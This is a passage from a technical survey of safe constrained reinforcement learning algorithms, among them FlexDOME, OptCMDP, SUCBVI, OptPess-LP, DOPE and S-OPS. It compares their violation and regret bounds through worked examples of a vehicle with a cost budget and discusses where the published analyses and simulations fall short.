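C_B = (1 + 8mH/ξ) × 4H√(2SA) × (H√S + H + 1) + (4mH/ξ)√(2H).

At first, M_t is larger than the slack, so no policy can meet the raised threshold. The main argument applies only once M_t has fallen to ξ/2. Before then, the proof bounds the violation in each episode by its largest possible value, H.

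Zuo and colleagues ran their simulations with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, one constraint and δ = 0.1. If the slack is 1, C_B is about 329,000 and the margin, ignoring the logarithm, is about 23,000 × t^(−1/6). The margin falls to ½ when t^(1/6) reaches about 46,000, which takes about 10^28 episodes. Including the logarithm raises the number of episodes to about 7 × 10^30, so the early phase would last about 2 × 10^14 years at a billion episodes per second.

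Almost all of the 329,000 in C_B covers errors in transitions and safety scores, multiplied by the largest value the multiplier can take. The last term, which covers the threshold estimate, contributes only 63, so unknown thresholds are not the reason C_B is large. Less slack increases the margin and also lowers the level the margin must fall to, so halving the slack makes the early phase almost 500 times longer, even ignoring the logarithm. Someone has to supply the slack in advance, as with SPOT's cap on the multiplier.

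With 7 × 10^30 early episodes and up to 5 units of violation in each, the bound is at least 3.5 × 10^31. A bound of exactly √T would be smaller for any run shorter than about 10^63 episodes. The proof's coefficient for the error from finite step sizes is also large, since it contains the factor exp(H(1 + 4mH/ξ + ln A)), which is about 10^49 for this problem.

Despite these figures, FlexDOME would probably violate the constraint very little. With the published margin, the multiplier would jump to its cap of 20 after the first episode and stay there throughout any feasible run. Safety would then count 20 times as much as reward, so the policy would move towards the safest one available. The agent would keep giving up reward for safety it doesn't need.

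### Simulations with a much smaller margin

For this reason, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10^(−5) and the exploration bonus by 10^(−3) in their simulations. With a slack of 1, the scaled margin falls from about 0.41 in the first episode to about 0.075 in the last, episode 80,000. Again leaving out logarithms, the scaled margin is about 0.23 × t^(−1/6), but the proof needs at least about 12,800 × t^(−1/6) to cover the largest estimation error, so the theorem doesn't apply to the version they tested.

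The experiments compared FlexDOME with UOpt-RPGPD and with Efroni and colleagues' unregularised algorithm on randomly generated problems, using five random seeds. In one setting, the threshold stayed at half the highest safety score any policy could achieve. In the other, the environment drew a new threshold for each episode from a normal distribution with that value as its mean and half that value as its standard deviation.

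With random thresholds, FlexDOME's violation stayed near zero and its cumulative strong violation levelled off. Both baselines oscillated, and their strong violation kept growing. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME was again the safest but had slightly more reward regret than UOpt-RPGPD. When Zuo and colleagues removed the regularisation, severe oscillations returned. A larger margin reduced violations further but increased reward regret.

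In the simulations, a version of FlexDOME that knew the true mean threshold performed only slightly better than the ordinary version, which is unsurprising because a single shared mean is easy to learn. The highest achievable safety score in these problems is close to 5, so the drawn thresholds have a mean just under 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. The average of 100 draws typically misses the mean by about 0.12, and the average of 80,000 draws by about 0.004. The simulations don't test thresholds that differ between roads or change over time. They also measure violations against the mean threshold, not the one drawn for each episode.

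The test problems are also unusual in that the safety score at every step is exactly one minus the reward, so the two totals always add up to 5. Every policy whose total safety score equals the threshold is therefore optimal, and each unit of safety above the threshold lowers the total reward by one unit. The agent never has to find a policy that scores high on both. It starts by choosing actions at random, which gives an average safety score of about 2.5 across such problems, so it usually begins fairly close to an optimal policy. The hard part is staying close while learning, which makes these problems a good test for oscillation but a poor one for exploration.

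The slack in these problems is also closer to 2.5 than to 1. Using 2.5 in the margin formula shortens the early phase to about 2 × 10^27 episodes, still far beyond the 80,000 in the simulations. The flat violation curves are evidence that a small, tuned margin works well with regularisation on problems of this kind, but they can't confirm the near-constant bound. Choosing the scaling factor required trial runs in which the experimenters could measure the true violation, which an agent on an unfamiliar road can't do.

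## Learning with optimistic cost estimates

FlexDOME keeps a safety margin while it learns. An agent can instead allow any policy that might meet the limit, given the data so far. Efroni and colleagues use this approach for limits on expected total cost, and Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) use it for limits that apply at every step in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*. In both settings, the agent knows the threshold but must learn the costs and transitions, and it starts without a safe baseline policy.

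### Planning with the lowest plausible cost

In cost form, the vehicle's threshold of 7 becomes a budget of 3. Fast driving has an expected cost of 4 and slow driving a cost of 1. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm OptCMDP handles such a budget as follows in each episode:

1. It averages the cost and reward samples for each state-action pair at each step, and records how often each next state followed.
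2. It subtracts a confidence width of order 1/√N from each average cost, and adds one to each average reward.
3. It puts an interval around each transition probability.
4. It solves a linear program, which picks a policy and a set of transition probabilities from within the intervals. Together they maximise the optimistic reward while keeping the optimistic cost within the budget.
5. It runs the policy and updates the counts.

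Suppose the vehicle knows its rewards, and its cost estimates are exactly right but have widths of 0.5 for fast driving and 0.8 for slow driving. The optimistic costs are then 3.5 and 0.2. The program chooses fast driving with probability of about 85%, which brings the optimistic cost to exactly 3. The true expected cost is about 3.55, so the policy violates the constraint by about 0.55, which is the average of the two widths weighted by how often the policy picks each style.

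The violation can never be larger than this kind of average. The program keeps the optimistic cost within the budget, so the true cost can exceed the budget only by the amount that optimism took off. Adding up the episodes gives

strong violation ≤ Σ (true cost of π_t − optimistic cost of π_t).

No term on the right is negative, so safe episodes don't cancel unsafe ones. The program has a solution whenever a safe policy exists, because that policy also satisfies the optimistic constraints. OptCMDP therefore doesn't need the stronger Slater condition.

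The linear program is large, since it has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step. For 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that makes 20,000 variables, and the agent solves the program again in every episode. A second version, OptCMDP-bonus, needs only 1,000. It treats the average transition probabilities as exact and subtracts a larger bonus from the costs instead:

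bonus = (width for the cost) + H × (sum of the widths for the transition probabilities).

The factor H is needed because an error in predicting the next state can throw off the estimate of later cost by up to H units. These bonuses add up along a trip, so the estimated total cost can fall as low as −√S × H², or about −447 in this example, although the true total lies between 0 and 10. SPOT cuts off such values during policy evaluation, but Efroni and colleagues found no way to build the cut-off into a linear program.

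### How visits add up to a √T bound

An optimistic agent can repeat an unsafe policy only while the confidence widths along its path are large. Each repetition raises the visit counts and shrinks those widths, so the agent eventually stops choosing that policy.

To see how fast this happens, suppose the width at the nth visit to a pair is c/√n. For any n, 1/√n is at most 2(√n − √(n−1)). Adding this up from 1 to N, everything on the right cancels except 2√N, so

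1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

The sum is about 18.6 for 100 visits and about 198.5 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many visits add only about ten times as much error.

At a given step, the agent makes T visits over T episodes, divided among SA state-action pairs. The sum of the square roots of the visit counts is largest when the counts are equal, so the total error at that step is at most 2c√(SAT), and the total over all H steps is at most 2cH√(SAT). With 100 pairs, 10,000 episodes and c = 1, the error per step is at most 2,000 if the agent spreads its visits evenly, but only 200 if it always visits the same pair.

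When only the costs must be learned, c is a logarithmic factor. The transitions are harder to learn. If an action can lead to B different states, the errors in their estimated probabilities add up to about √(B/N), and each error is multiplied by a later cost of up to H. This makes c of order H√B and the whole bound of order H²√(SABT).

Efroni and colleagues published a bound of H²√(SBT), which omits the number of actions A. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the bound with A included. That must be right, because even with one state and one step, an agent choosing among A options can lose on the order of √(AT). Zuo and He's bounds for SPOT also omit A.

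The analysis needs one more step because violation is an expected value under the policy, while the counts record actual trips. Efroni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every count is at least half its expected value minus a logarithmic term. In the 20-state example, with a failure probability of 5%, that term is about 110 visits, so this lower bound is positive for a pair only once its expected count passes about 220.

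The full bounds also contain terms that don't grow with T. If all hidden constants and logarithms are set to 1, B is 20 and A is included, OptCMDP's bound falls below the trivial limit HT after about 230,000 episodes. OptCMDP-bonus's bound does so after about 450 million episodes, almost entirely because its fixed term is larger.

### Replacing the program with a multiplier

Efroni and colleagues also analyse two algorithms that avoid linear programs over policies. OptDual-CMDP finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier by working backwards from the last step, then raises or lowers the multiplier according to the optimistic violation. OptPrimalDual-CMDP, from which SPOT takes most of its updates, changes the policy only slightly in each episode. The table gives the published bounds for m constraints, omitting logarithms and terms that don't grow with T. As in SPOT's bounds,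 ρ is a reward gap divided by the slack.

| Algorithm | Reward regret | Violation | Kind of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²√(SBT) | H²√(SBT) | strong |
| OptCMDP-bonus | H²√(SBT) | H²√(SBT) | strong |
| OptDual-CMDP | H√((SBH² + ρ²m)T) | (1 + 1/ρ)H²√(mSBT) | weak |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | H²√((SB + ρ²m²)T) | (1 + 1/ρ)H²√(mSBT) + mH²√T | weak |

All four bounds hold at every point of the run simultaneously, so they also limit the violation if someone stops the agent early. The first two algorithms also have strong reward bounds.

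The multiplier versions have weaker guarantees because they only penalize violations of the optimistic constraint and never enforce it within an episode. Efroni and colleagues believed that this weakness came from OptDual-CMDP itself rather than from their proof. The vehicle's cycle of two fast trips and one slow trip supports this view, because it persists with smaller multiplier steps.

They left open whether any multiplier-based method could do better. Müller and colleagues partly answered this with a regularised method that has a rate of T^0.93. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reached √T for both strong regret and strong violation without optimising over occupancy measures.

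The CPD-PO algorithm sets the multiplier to one of two values. If the current policy meets the optimistic constraint, the multiplier is zero. Otherwise it is (H + 1)/slack, which is 5.5 for the vehicle. The agent therefore receives a large penalty for a shortfall but no reward for a surplus. Under this rule, always driving fast is worth 8 − 5.5 = 2.5, always driving slowly is worth 5, and the best safe mixture is worth 7. Unlike OptCMDP, CPD-PO needs the Slater condition and must be given the slack in advance.

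Zhu and colleagues' method requires neither. Their comparison table lists only weak violation for Efroni and colleagues, which is correct for the multiplier versions but not for OptCMDP. Zhu and colleagues also show where the remaining regret comes from. If the rewards are fixed and a perfect simulator supplies accurate rewards and transitions, the regret no longer grows with the number of episodes.

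Most of the progress since then has relaxed the conditions or reduced the factors in front of √T. The guarantees in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* don't deteriorate as the slack approaches zero, and the algorithm's computation doesn't grow with the number of states if it has access to the features. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, the part of the violation bound that comes from learning is of order √(SAH³T). For the 20-state example, this part is about 14 times smaller than OptCMDP's bound, but the full bound also has terms for the chosen tolerance and approximate planning.

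### SUCBVI: limits on every step

Xiong and colleagues limit the cost of each state instead of the total. A state is unsafe if its mean cost exceeds a known threshold, and every visit to such a state adds the excess to the violation. The agent sees a noisy cost sample whenever it enters a state.

Their algorithm, SUCBVI (Safe UCBVI, after an earlier exploration algorithm without constraints), starts by treating every state as safe. In each episode it does the following:

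1. It subtracts a confidence width from each state's average cost, and marks the state as unsafe only if the result is still above the threshold.
2. It works backwards from the last step. If every action in a state has at some point led to a marked state, it marks that state too, for that step and all earlier ones.
3. In unmarked states, it rules out actions that have led to marked states and picks the most rewarding of the rest, using optimistic estimates.
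4. It runs this policy and adds any new transitions to its record.

Suppose a valley road leads to a flooded stretch with a mean cost of 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. With 20 states, 10,000 episodes and a failure probability of 5%, the confidence width after N visits is about 5.5/√N. If the average observed cost matches the true mean, the agent marks the flooded stretch as unsafe after 191 visits, with a total violation of about 76. If every way out of the valley has led to the flood, the agent then marks the valley road as unsafe too, and takes the hill road at the junction before it, where it still has a safe choice.

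The agent learns about transitions only by experiencing them. If an action leads to the flood 1% of the time, the agent needs 100 tries on average to find out. Once it has seen an action lead to the flood a single time, it rules that action out for as long as the flooded stretch stays marked, even if the true risk is one in a million. In marked states, no action is completely safe, so the agent ignores safety and maximises reward, even if one action is far riskier than another.

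For T episodes, Xiong and colleagues prove that

step-wise violation ≤ Õ( √(SHT) + S²AH² ).

The first term comes from the earlier counting argument, with HT visits spread over S states. The second covers transitions the agent has not seen before. After each one, the agent may be in danger for the rest of the episode, at a cost of up to H. There are at most S²AH such first sightings, so in the 20-state example this term is 200,000, more than the largest possible violation in 10,000 episodes. This count is pessimistic, and if each action can lead to only two states, the same argument gives 20,000.

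If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, the first term becomes S/gap, and the bound grows with T only through logarithms. The flooded stretch has a gap of 0.4, and the proof shows that it is visited at most 760 times. With a gap of 0.1, the limit would be about 12,000 visits.

The reward regret is of order H²√(SAT), according to the paper's abstract. The main theorem's bound is smaller by a factor of √H, but its proof sums the errors as if the agent kept one count per state-action pair. SUCBVI keeps a separate count for each step, which leads to the bound in the abstract.

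These results require only that the problem is finite, the threshold is known, and some policy that starts from the initial state never enters an unsafe state. The agent does not need to be given that policy or a list of safe actions.

### Why the violation can't be much smaller

Xiong and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Any algorithm whose expected reward regret is at most HT/24 on every problem must have an expected violation of order √(SHT) on some problem.

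The proof uses a road network with n destinations. One is safe but earns nothing. The others earn a reward at every step but exceed the safety threshold by a tiny amount Δ, though in some versions of the problem one of them is safe. Telling a safe destination from an unsafe one takes about 1/Δ² visits, and each visit to an unsafe one adds Δ to the violation. Checking all n destinations therefore adds about n/Δ. If Δ is of order √(n/(HT)), which is about the smallest difference the agent can detect, the total violation is of order √(nHT).

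The worst case therefore consists of many very small violations. For 20 states, 10 steps and 10,000 episodes, Δ is only about 0.006. FlexDOME's near-constant bound is compatible with this result because it limits an expected total, so slack at one point can offset exploration at another.

In October 2026, Zuo and colleagues extended the approach to costs that depend on the action and the step as well as the state. Their algorithm, SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), has a violation of at most Õ(H√(SAT) + S²AH²). The agent must learn SAH separate costs instead of S, which makes the first term larger by a factor of √(HA), or about 7 in the example.

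SVAE mainly improves reward regret. Its regret bound depends on how much total rewards vary under safe policies and how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions. If every safe policy's total reward is free of randomness, regret grows only polylogarithmically with T. Safety limits can make learning easier, because ruling out unsafe actions may also remove random outcomes that make rewards hard to estimate. Zuo and colleagues prove that every algorithm's regret must depend on both quantities.

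Xiong and colleagues tested SUCBVI for 20,000 episodes in a grid with 25 states and 4 actions. SUCBVI's reward converged to the best that a step-wise safe policy can earn, while OptCMDP-bonus and two other methods for limits on total cost converged to policies with low expected violation. Because those methods pursued a different goal, the comparison illustrates the difference between the two kinds of limit more than the quality of the algorithms. All costs were 0 or 1 and the threshold was 0.5, so the gap between the costs and the threshold was large and unsafe states were easy to recognise. Xiong and colleagues kept the grid small because OptCMDP-bonus had to solve a linear program in every episode, which made it extremely slow.

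### When early violations are acceptable

A √T bound still permits many violations, especially early on. If the violation in episode t is 5/√t, the total after 10,000 episodes is about 1,000. Half of this comes from the first quarter of the run, and about a tenth from the first 100 episodes. By episode 10,000, the violation per episode has fallen to 0.05, but the total keeps growing and reaches about 10,000 after a million episodes.

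Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers soft limits appropriate for exploration in simulation, for constraints that express preferences, and for violations the system can recover from, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit. Zuo and He suggest optimistic thresholds for loosely constrained resource allocation.

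The review calls for hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with collisions, aircraft attitude and power grid voltage. An optimistic agent is unsuitable there because it may have to enter a dangerous state dozens or hundreds of times before it has enough evidence to avoid it. The review recommends soft penalties during training and a strict filter on actions once the system is in use. That works if the agent trains in a simulator, but one that must learn on real roads needs protection starting with its first trip.

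## Zero violation with pessimistic costs and a known safe policy

An agent given a safe baseline policy can stay within its limit from the first trip. It relies on the baseline at first and uses other policies only as far as their highest plausible costs allow. From here on, b is the cost budget, b₀ the baseline's expected cost and ξ = b − b₀ the slack. For the vehicle, the baseline is slow driving, with b = 3, b₀ = 1 and ξ = 2. The algorithms assume that b is known, but an agent that has to learn the threshold can incorporate it into the costs, as in the correction to SPOT.

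### Unknown costs with known transitions

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows the transitions but not the rewards or costs. Their example is a rover exploring Mars. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, raises each average cost ĉ by a confidence width:

c̃ = min{ 1, ĉ + √( ln(SA(m + 1)π²t³/(3δ)) / (2 max{1, N}) ) }.

Here t is the number of steps so far and π is the mathematical constant. C-UCRL raises the average rewards in the same way, then solves a linear program to find the most rewarding policy whose raised cost is within the budget.

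The safety proof is short. If q is the share of time that a policy spends at each state-action pair, then

true cost = Σ q c ≤ Σ q c̃ ≤ b,

as long as every confidence interval holds. The agent can compute q exactly because it knows the transitions.

This problem has no episodes, so b limits the long-run average cost per step. C-UCRL works in rounds, and in round k it runs the baseline for h steps and the new policy for (k − 1)h steps. With h = 100, a million steps take about 141 rounds, and the baseline takes only 1.4% of the steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs meets the limit, and the reward regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4). The schedule may explain this rate. Only the baseline guarantees visits, and the number of baseline steps grows as √T, so some confidence widths may shrink as slowly as T^(−1/4). An error of that size on each of T steps adds up to T^(3/4).

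The linear program may have no solution at first, because every raised cost is 1 before any visits and no policy can meet a limit below 1. Zheng and Ratliff assume the baseline phase is long enough to prevent this, and in practice they extend it until a solution exists. Their regret rate doesn't show how the slack affects learning. In their small examples, C-UCRL converged to the best policy, while a risk-sensitive version of an unconstrained algorithm didn't.

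### OptPess-LP and the price of unknown transitions

If the agent has to estimate the transitions, raising the costs by their own widths isn't enough, because a policy may reach expensive states more often than the agent predicts. Liu and colleagues add a second penalty for this in OptPess-LP:

pessimistic cost = ĉ + (1 + HS)β, where β = √( ln(16S²AHT/δ) / max{1, N} ).

The 1 covers noise in the cost samples, and the HS covers errors in the S transition probabilities, as in OptCMDP-bonus.

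The agent runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below (b + b₀)/2, the midpoint between its true cost b₀ and the budget b. It then solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most b.

This can take a very long time. Suppose the problem has 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a failure probability of 5%, and the run lasts a billion trips. Suppose also that slow driving passes through the same ten state-action pairs on every trip and that its average costs are exactly right. Each pair's penalty is about 1,213/√N, and the ten penalties must add up to less than the slack of 1. That takes 147 million trips, each of which earns 2 less than the best safe policy. With half the slack, it would take four times as many.

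Pessimism also excludes the best policy for a while, so Liu and colleagues raise the reward estimates to compensate. Their reward bonus is β times

1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/ξ,

which is 21 times the cost penalty for the vehicle. The last term comes from a mixing argument. Suppose the best policy has a pessimistic cost of b + x, and the baseline has one of at most b − ξ/2. A mixture that uses the best policy with probability γ fits the budget if

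γx ≤ (1 − γ)ξ/2.

At the largest such γ, the mixture loses at most (1 − γ)H = γ × 2Hx/ξ in reward. The pessimistic estimate overstates a policy's cost by at most twice its penalties, so x is at most 2(1 + HS) times the sum of β along the trip. Substituting this bound for x shows that the loss is at most γ times the last term of the bonus. The mixture's optimistic reward is therefore at least as high as the best policy's true reward, and the linear program's solution has an optimistic reward at least as high as the mixture's.

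The price of this optimism is a factor of 1/ξ in the regret. With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode's policy violates the constraint and

reward regret ≤ Õ( H³√(S³AT)/ξ + H⁵S³A/min{ξ, ξ²} ).

Halving the slack doubles the first term. It also quadruples the second if the slack is already below 1.

### Bounded violation without a safe policy

OptPess-PrimalDual, from the same paper, needs only the cost b₀ that some safe policy achieves, not the policy itself. It uses optimistic costs, ĉ − (1 + HS)β, and tightens the budget by a shrinking margin:

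ε_t = 5H²√(S³A) × (ℓ_t + 1)/√(tℓ_t), where ℓ_t = ln(16S²AHt/δ).

After each episode, the multiplier λ becomes max{0, λ + estimated cost + ε_t − b}. The next policy maximises the optimistic reward minus λ/(ξH√t) times the optimistic cost. The agent finds this policy by working backwards from the last step, as in OptDual-CMDP.

The reward regret has the same leading term as for OptPess-LP, and the weak violation stays below a very large constant. In the 20-state example, the margin falls to half the vehicle's slack only after about 4 × 10¹¹ trips, and the proof allows a violation of up to 7 on each trip before then. The large multiplier may not help much early on, because optimistic costs are lowest for the pairs with the fewest visits. A strong preference for low cost then sends the agent to unfamiliar pairs, whether or not they are safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates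 the constraint in its first episodes.

### DOPE: optimism about the transitions

Bura and colleagues argue that OptPess-LP is so pessimistic that it discourages exploration. Their algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), uses a penalty that depends on the estimated probability p̂ of each next state:

pessimistic cost = ĉ + √(L′/N) + H × Σ ( √(4p̂(1 − p̂)L/N) + 14L/(3N) ).

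The sum runs over next states, and L and L′ are logarithms. The values of √(p̂(1 − p̂)) add up to 1 for an action with only two equally likely outcomes, and to at most √S for any action. The corresponding factor in OptPess-LP is always S.

DOPE also raises the rewards, by an amount proportional to 1/ξ, and, like OptCMDP, plans with the most favourable transition probabilities. The penalty is large enough to cover the difference between these probabilities and the true ones, so the policy remains safe.

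The agent runs the baseline for a preset number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/ξ². After that, the program has a solution with high probability. If every action has two equally likely outcomes, the baseline phase in the vehicle example lasts about 670,000 trips instead of 147 million. The reward regret is at most Õ(H³S√(AT)/ξ), which improves on OptPess-LP by a factor of √S.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, found a minor flaw in this penalty. It can increase when the estimate p̂ changes, but the proof needs it never to increase. They replace the sum with an upper bound that depends only on the visit count. This keeps the regret rate but gives up the advantage of having few outcomes, as the penalties for one pair show:

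| Visits | OptPess-LP | DOPE, two outcomes | DOPE with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.1 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| 1 million | 1.21 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 100 million | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.10 |

With 20 states, the repaired penalty is hardly better than the one in OptPess-LP. A better repair should be possible. The agent could use the smallest penalty so far for each state-action pair and consider only transition probabilities that lie within every interval it has computed.

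### Simulations of both algorithms

Bura and colleagues coded OptPess-LP themselves because, they say, Liu and colleagues reported no empirical results and nobody had implemented it before. They compared it with DOPE and OptCMDP on two small problems, averaging the results over 20 runs.

One problem has three states in a circle. The agent can move to the next state or stay, and staying adds 1 to the constraint cost. An episode has six steps and the budget is 3. Bura and colleagues describe the state's number as a further cost of staying, but they presumably mean it as a reward, because otherwise always moving would minimize both costs.

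The other problem is media streaming, with a buffer of up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow service, which delivers one with probability 0.1. It tries to keep the buffer from emptying while using the fast service at most five times on average. In both problems, the baseline was the best policy under a fifth of the actual budget, which left a slack of 2.4 in the circle problem and 4 in streaming.

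DOPE and OptPess-LP had zero strong violation throughout, while OptCMDP's violation was large. OptCMDP's reward regret was low, as expected for an agent that can explore freely. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to about √T. OptPess-LP kept using the baseline policy for much longer, and in the streaming problem its regret was still growing linearly after DOPE's had slowed. An older heuristic, AlwaysSafe, also avoided violations in the circle but didn't reach √T regret within the run.

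These results support Bura and colleagues' criticism of OptPess-LP, at least on problems this small. They also show that regret depends on more than the baseline's slack. Less conservative baselines led to somewhat lower regret, although the bounds get worse as slack shrinks. Such baselines also earn more reward while the agent depends on them, which the bounds don't account for.

### Replacing Hoeffding-style penalties

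DOPE's penalty accounts for the variance of the transition estimates, but it still multiplies each error by H, as if the later cost could be anything between 0 and H at every step. Yu and colleagues remove part of this excess in DOPE+. By the law of total variance, the variances from the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole trip's cost, which is at most of order H². For ten steps, the variances add up to at most about 100, so the standard deviations add up to at most about 32, compared with 100 if every step were treated as a worst case.

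The regret bound falls by a factor of √H, to Õ(H^2.5 S√(AT)/ξ). This factor is about 3 for episodes of ten steps and 10 for episodes of a hundred. When the slack ξ is proportional to H, the bound is within a factor of √S of the lower bound for unconstrained problems.

The improvement applies only to very long runs. The main part of the penalty has a coefficient of 8√H in DOPE+ and 2H in the repaired DOPE, so the DOPE+ coefficient is smaller only when episodes have more than 16 steps. DOPE+ also adds a term of about 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the visit count. In the 20-state example, this term is still about 3,750 after 100 million visits, although the total cost of an episode can't exceed 10. A practical version would need much smaller constants, and the safety proof wouldn't cover it.

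### Mixing from the first trip

The mixing rule from the two-route example avoids the long baseline phase. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, from October 2026, applies it to whole policies. Let w be the learned policy's highest plausible cost, capped at H. If w is above the budget, the agent runs the baseline with probability

λ = (w − b)/(w − b₀)

and the learned policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most λb₀ + (1 − λ)w = b.

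Before the first trip, w is 10 for the vehicle, so λ is 7/9 and the agent can try its learned policy on 22% of trips. When w has fallen to 5, λ is ½. OptPess-LP can't try its learned policy this early because it uses an inflated estimate of the baseline's cost, even though the true cost is known. It also doesn't cap its estimates, so before any visits a ten-step trip has a pessimistic cost of about 12,000.

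The mixing rule is part of S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), an algorithm from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. S-OPS allows rewards to change arbitrarily from episode to episode, but assumes that costs are random with fixed means. It learns a policy under optimistic cost estimates, then applies the rule to make that policy safe. Regret compares the agent with the best single safe policy in hindsight.

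The original analysis of S-OPS had regret growing with 1/ξ² when the slack is below 1. The 2026 paper reduces this to 1/ξ by rearranging the mixing rule:

λξ = (1 − λ)(w − b).

The left side is the slack that the baseline provides, and the right side is the excess cost that the agent must allow for. The excess is weighted by 1 − λ, the probability of running the learned policy, and the trips on which the agent runs that policy supply the data that reduces the excess. The earlier proof counted the excess in full on every trip.

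The same paper also handles baselines with little slack. If the vehicle's baseline has a cost of 2.8, its slack is only 0.2, although slow driving would have a slack of 2. The paper's new algorithm, MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), first searches for a policy with more slack, mixing with the original baseline to stay safe. It computes an optimistic estimate of ρ, the largest slack any policy achieves, and a pessimistic estimate of the slack of the policy it has found. When the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, that policy becomes the new baseline.

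The search takes on the order of 1/(ξρ) episodes, and the regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(ξρ), ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. A matching lower bound shows that an agent that must always be safe can't avoid either term. The 1/(ξρ) term arises because, if the costs of two actions differ by about ρ, telling them apart takes about 1/ρ² samples. Until then the agent can safely try them in only a fraction of about ξ/ρ of its episodes, so collecting the samples takes about 1/(ξρ) episodes.

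The next table compares the leading terms of the bounds in one notation, leaving out logarithms.

| Algorithm | Rewards | Leading term of reward regret | Effect of halving the baseline's slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | fixed mean | H³√(S³AT)/ξ | doubles |
| DOPE | fixed mean | H³S√(AT)/ξ | doubles |
| DOPE+ | fixed mean | H^2.5 S√(AT)/ξ | doubles |
| S-OPS | arbitrary | H³S√(AT)/ξ | doubles |
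| MA-OPS | arbitrary | H³S√(AT)/ρ | none |

Searching for more slack isn't always worthwhile. In the 20-state example, with a slack of 0.2, ρ = 2 and all hidden constants and logarithms set to 1, the regret bound of MA-OPS falls below that of S-OPS only after about 1.6 billion episodes. Before that, the fixed amount the search adds to the bound is larger than the reduction from the extra slack.

### Measuring the baseline's slack

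The mixing rule requires an upper limit on b₀, and an operator may trust a cautious policy without knowing its expected cost. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by running the baseline repeatedly and averaging its total cost per trip. For one constraint on the total cost, the confidence width after t trips is

w_t = H √( ln(4T/δ) / (2t) ).

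The agent stops when the budget minus the average cost is at least 3w_t. It then uses the average cost plus w_t as its upper bound on b₀.

For the vehicle, with T = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the width w_t is about 26.1/√t. If the average equals the true cost of 1, the agent stops when 3w_t, or 78.2/√t, falls to 2, after about 1,530 trips. The width is then 0.67, so the agent treats the baseline's cost as 1.67 and its slack as 1.33. In the worst case, the average is too high by one width, and the agent stops when 4w_t falls to 2, after about 2,720 trips. In both cases, the agent certifies at least half of the true slack of 2.

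The number of trips grows with 1/ξ². A slack of 1 takes about 6,120 trips, and a slack of 0.5 would take about 24,500, which is more than the whole run. If the vehicle also has to learn the threshold, it can average the difference between the safety scores and the threshold samples. When the threshold samples lie between 0 and 1 at each step, this difference has twice the range of the safety scores alone, so the vehicle needs about 6,120 trips for a slack of 2.

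These figures are far smaller than the 147 million trips that OptPess-LP uses on its baseline. Measuring the cost of one policy takes a single average, however many states there are. The agent needs separate visit counts only to predict the costs of policies it hasn't run.

The stopping rule assumes that the baseline is safe and measures only how safe it is. If the baseline is unsafe, the agent will probably keep using it until the run ends. A second test could prevent this by stopping the agent when the average cost minus the width exceeds the budget.

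After the measurement, Li and colleagues use a mixing rule much like the one in S-OPS to learn policies that balance several rewards. Every policy is safe with high probability. The final policy's distance from the best one shrinks as 1/√T, but the bound on that distance grows with 1/ξ², so halving the slack ξ quadruples the bound.

### If no safe policy is available

The main objection to all of these guarantees is that there may be no known safe policy for an unfamiliar problem. Bura and colleagues reply that such a policy is necessary, and they are right, since the agent has to choose its first policy without any data. But their reply doesn't tell an operator how to find one.

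Li and colleagues say such policies are often available in practice, and give the example of a rule-based driving controller that prioritises collision avoidance and keeps to strict speed limits. The example is convincing for familiar roads. On a road with an unknown threshold, a cautious controller may well be safe, but its caution doesn't show how much slack it has, if any. The baseline doesn't have to be good at the task, though. A controller that drives too slowly to be useful as a final policy could still provide enough slack to learn a better one.

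If no safe policy is available, the agent can look for one and accept some violations. Li and colleagues use two learners. One chooses policies to lower a weighted sum of the costs, and the other puts more weight on the constraints with the least slack. When the accumulated slack is large enough to rule out chance, the agent builds a baseline by choosing at random among the policies it has run. From then on, every policy it runs is safe with high probability.

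The total violation doesn't grow with the length of the run, but it can be large. The search takes on the order of (H⁴S²A + mH²)/ρ² episodes. With constants and logarithms set to 1, this is about 5 million trips for the vehicle in the 20-state example, and the proof allows a violation of up to 10 on each trip.

Log-barrier methods, one of which Tingting Ni and Maryam Kamgarpour analysed for CMDPs in 2025, need no model of the transitions. The agent improves its policy in small steps to maximise

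reward + μ ln(b − cost).

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, which pushes the policy away from the limit. For the vehicle, the best policy under this objective leaves a slack of exactly μ, so μ has the same effect on reward as a safety margin of that size. The agent estimates each step from sampled trips instead of keeping counts for every pair. It still has to start from a safe policy, because the logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds the budget.

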